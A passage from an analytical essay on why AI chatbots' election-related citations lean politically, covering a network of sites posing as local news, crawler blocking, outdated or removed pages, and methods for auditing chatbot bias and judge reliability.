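NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, found something similar. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. They belong to a group of 37 sites, mostly promoting Democrats, that the security firm VisionHeight identified. NPR couldn't find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half, according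 to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT's answer may well be true, but if McCann's opponent had no similar site, the comparison partly measured who had published more pages for chatbots to find.

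Source raters may not reach a new site like this before the election. Its name may also help it, because most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question. But chatbots don't have to cite such sites. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting them.

The network also affects the wider question of partisan asymmetry. Most studies of low-quality sources count the links people share on social media, so they would miss sites that chatbots read but hardly anybody shares. The sites in this network mostly favour the left. AI tools can write local stories very cheaply, so a similar network could change the supply of poor sources on either side within a single campaign.

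AI assistants can give bad answers even when they use good sources, because a page from an excellent source may be out of date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a much larger audit, commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, which covered 151,872 answers about 63 battleground races, with 1,571,181 citations. Some of the information was out of date, and accuracy differed substantially between platforms and between English and Spanish.

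### How access changes the mix

A chatbot can cite only the pages it can access. Publishers can tell AI companies not to collect their pages, and those that invest most in reporting have the most to lose from giving it away. The newsletter Anchor Change argues that publishers' contracts, scraping policies and licensing deals increasingly determine what people see when they ask civic questions, although the people making these decisions aren't thinking about elections.

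Suppose, with invented numbers, that each political side has 100 outlets, of which 80 are good on side A and 40 on side B. If 60% of good outlets and 10% of poor ones block crawlers, an assistant is left with the following:

| | Side A | Side B | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outlets it can read | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Poor outlets it can read | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| All outlets it can read | 50 | 70 | 120 |

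Blocking has lowered the share of good outlets among readable outlets from 60% to 40%. It has also shifted the readable outlets towards side B, which has the worse sources, even though good outlets on both sides block at the same rate. An assistant that cites readable outlets at random will lean towards B. One that applies a quality test will cite A's outlets twice as often as B's, as it would without blocking, but blocking leaves it fewer than half as many good outlets to choose from.

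If the right has more of the low-quality outlets, blocking alone should make source lists lean right. The audits of search tools and fact-checking models found that they lean left, so something else must outweigh the effect of blocking, such as a quality test, the models' preferences, or deals that give AI companies access to left-leaning newspapers.

Web pages can also disappear. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported on an audit by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, of chatbots' answers about elections. Many of the broken links in those answers were to government sources, and the Trump administration had removed various publications on election security. When an official report on ineligible ballots is no longer online, even an assistant with good judgment has to rely on second-hand accounts.

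A list of citations is even harder to interpret when it includes copies of articles. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies in preference to the originals. Yahoo, the outlet Claude cited most, republishes other organisations' reporting, so an auditor who looks up Yahoo's score may be rating the wrong newsroom.

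### What a left-leaning source list can mean

A chatbot might cite left-leaning sources more often because it can reach more of them, because more of them are good, or because it chooses them over equally good sources on the right. The three causes multiply:

left citations ÷ right citations = (A_L ÷ A_R) × (Q_L ÷ Q_R) × (B_L ÷ B_R).

A is the number of relevant pages from each side that the chatbot can reach, Q is the share of them that meet a fair standard of quality, and B is how often it cites each page that does, assuming it cites no others. An auditor who counts citations learns only their product. If a list has three left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one, the chatbot may be citing left-leaning pages three times as often as equally good right-leaning ones. Or twice as many of the left's pages may meet the standard, with bias accounting for the remaining factor of 1.5. Or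 there may be three times as many relevant left-leaning pages and no bias.

Only a B ratio other than 1 would mean the chatbot itself is biased. To estimate this ratio, an auditor needs a measure of quality that both sides accept, such as ratings from a politically balanced panel.

Political lean is hard to judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds tests of AI systems, trains automated judges to follow experts' standards. Two experts first applied each standard independently, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.83 on the type of source cited, 0.72 on whether an answer was approximately neutral, and 0.65 on which way the other answers leaned, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. Audits are therefore likely to be more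 reliable on the kinds of source a chatbot uses than on its political lean, which is usually what people argue about.

Auditors who use a language model as the judge also need to be careful. When Goldfarb and colleagues gave an AI agent only a short description of the task, its agreement with experts on which sources were problematic was barely above chance (0.03), compared with 0.79 for a judge that followed the experts' standards. Part of this gap is probably due to differing definitions, because the experts counted all commercial and informal sources as problematic, while the agent had to invent its own scale.

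Auditors can learn more by recording each stage of a search, as Miyazaki and Thompson did when they traced what the models searched for, found and cited. If the pages a model finds already lean left, the cause is probably the search tool or the supply of pages. If the pages it cites lean further left than the pages it finds, the model's own selection is the cause. Swapping the outlets' names, as Khan and colleagues did, would show how much that selection depends on the outlets' reputations. Running the same searches with and without an instruction to be politically neutral would show whether the instruction changes which pages the model cites, and whether the new ones are worse.
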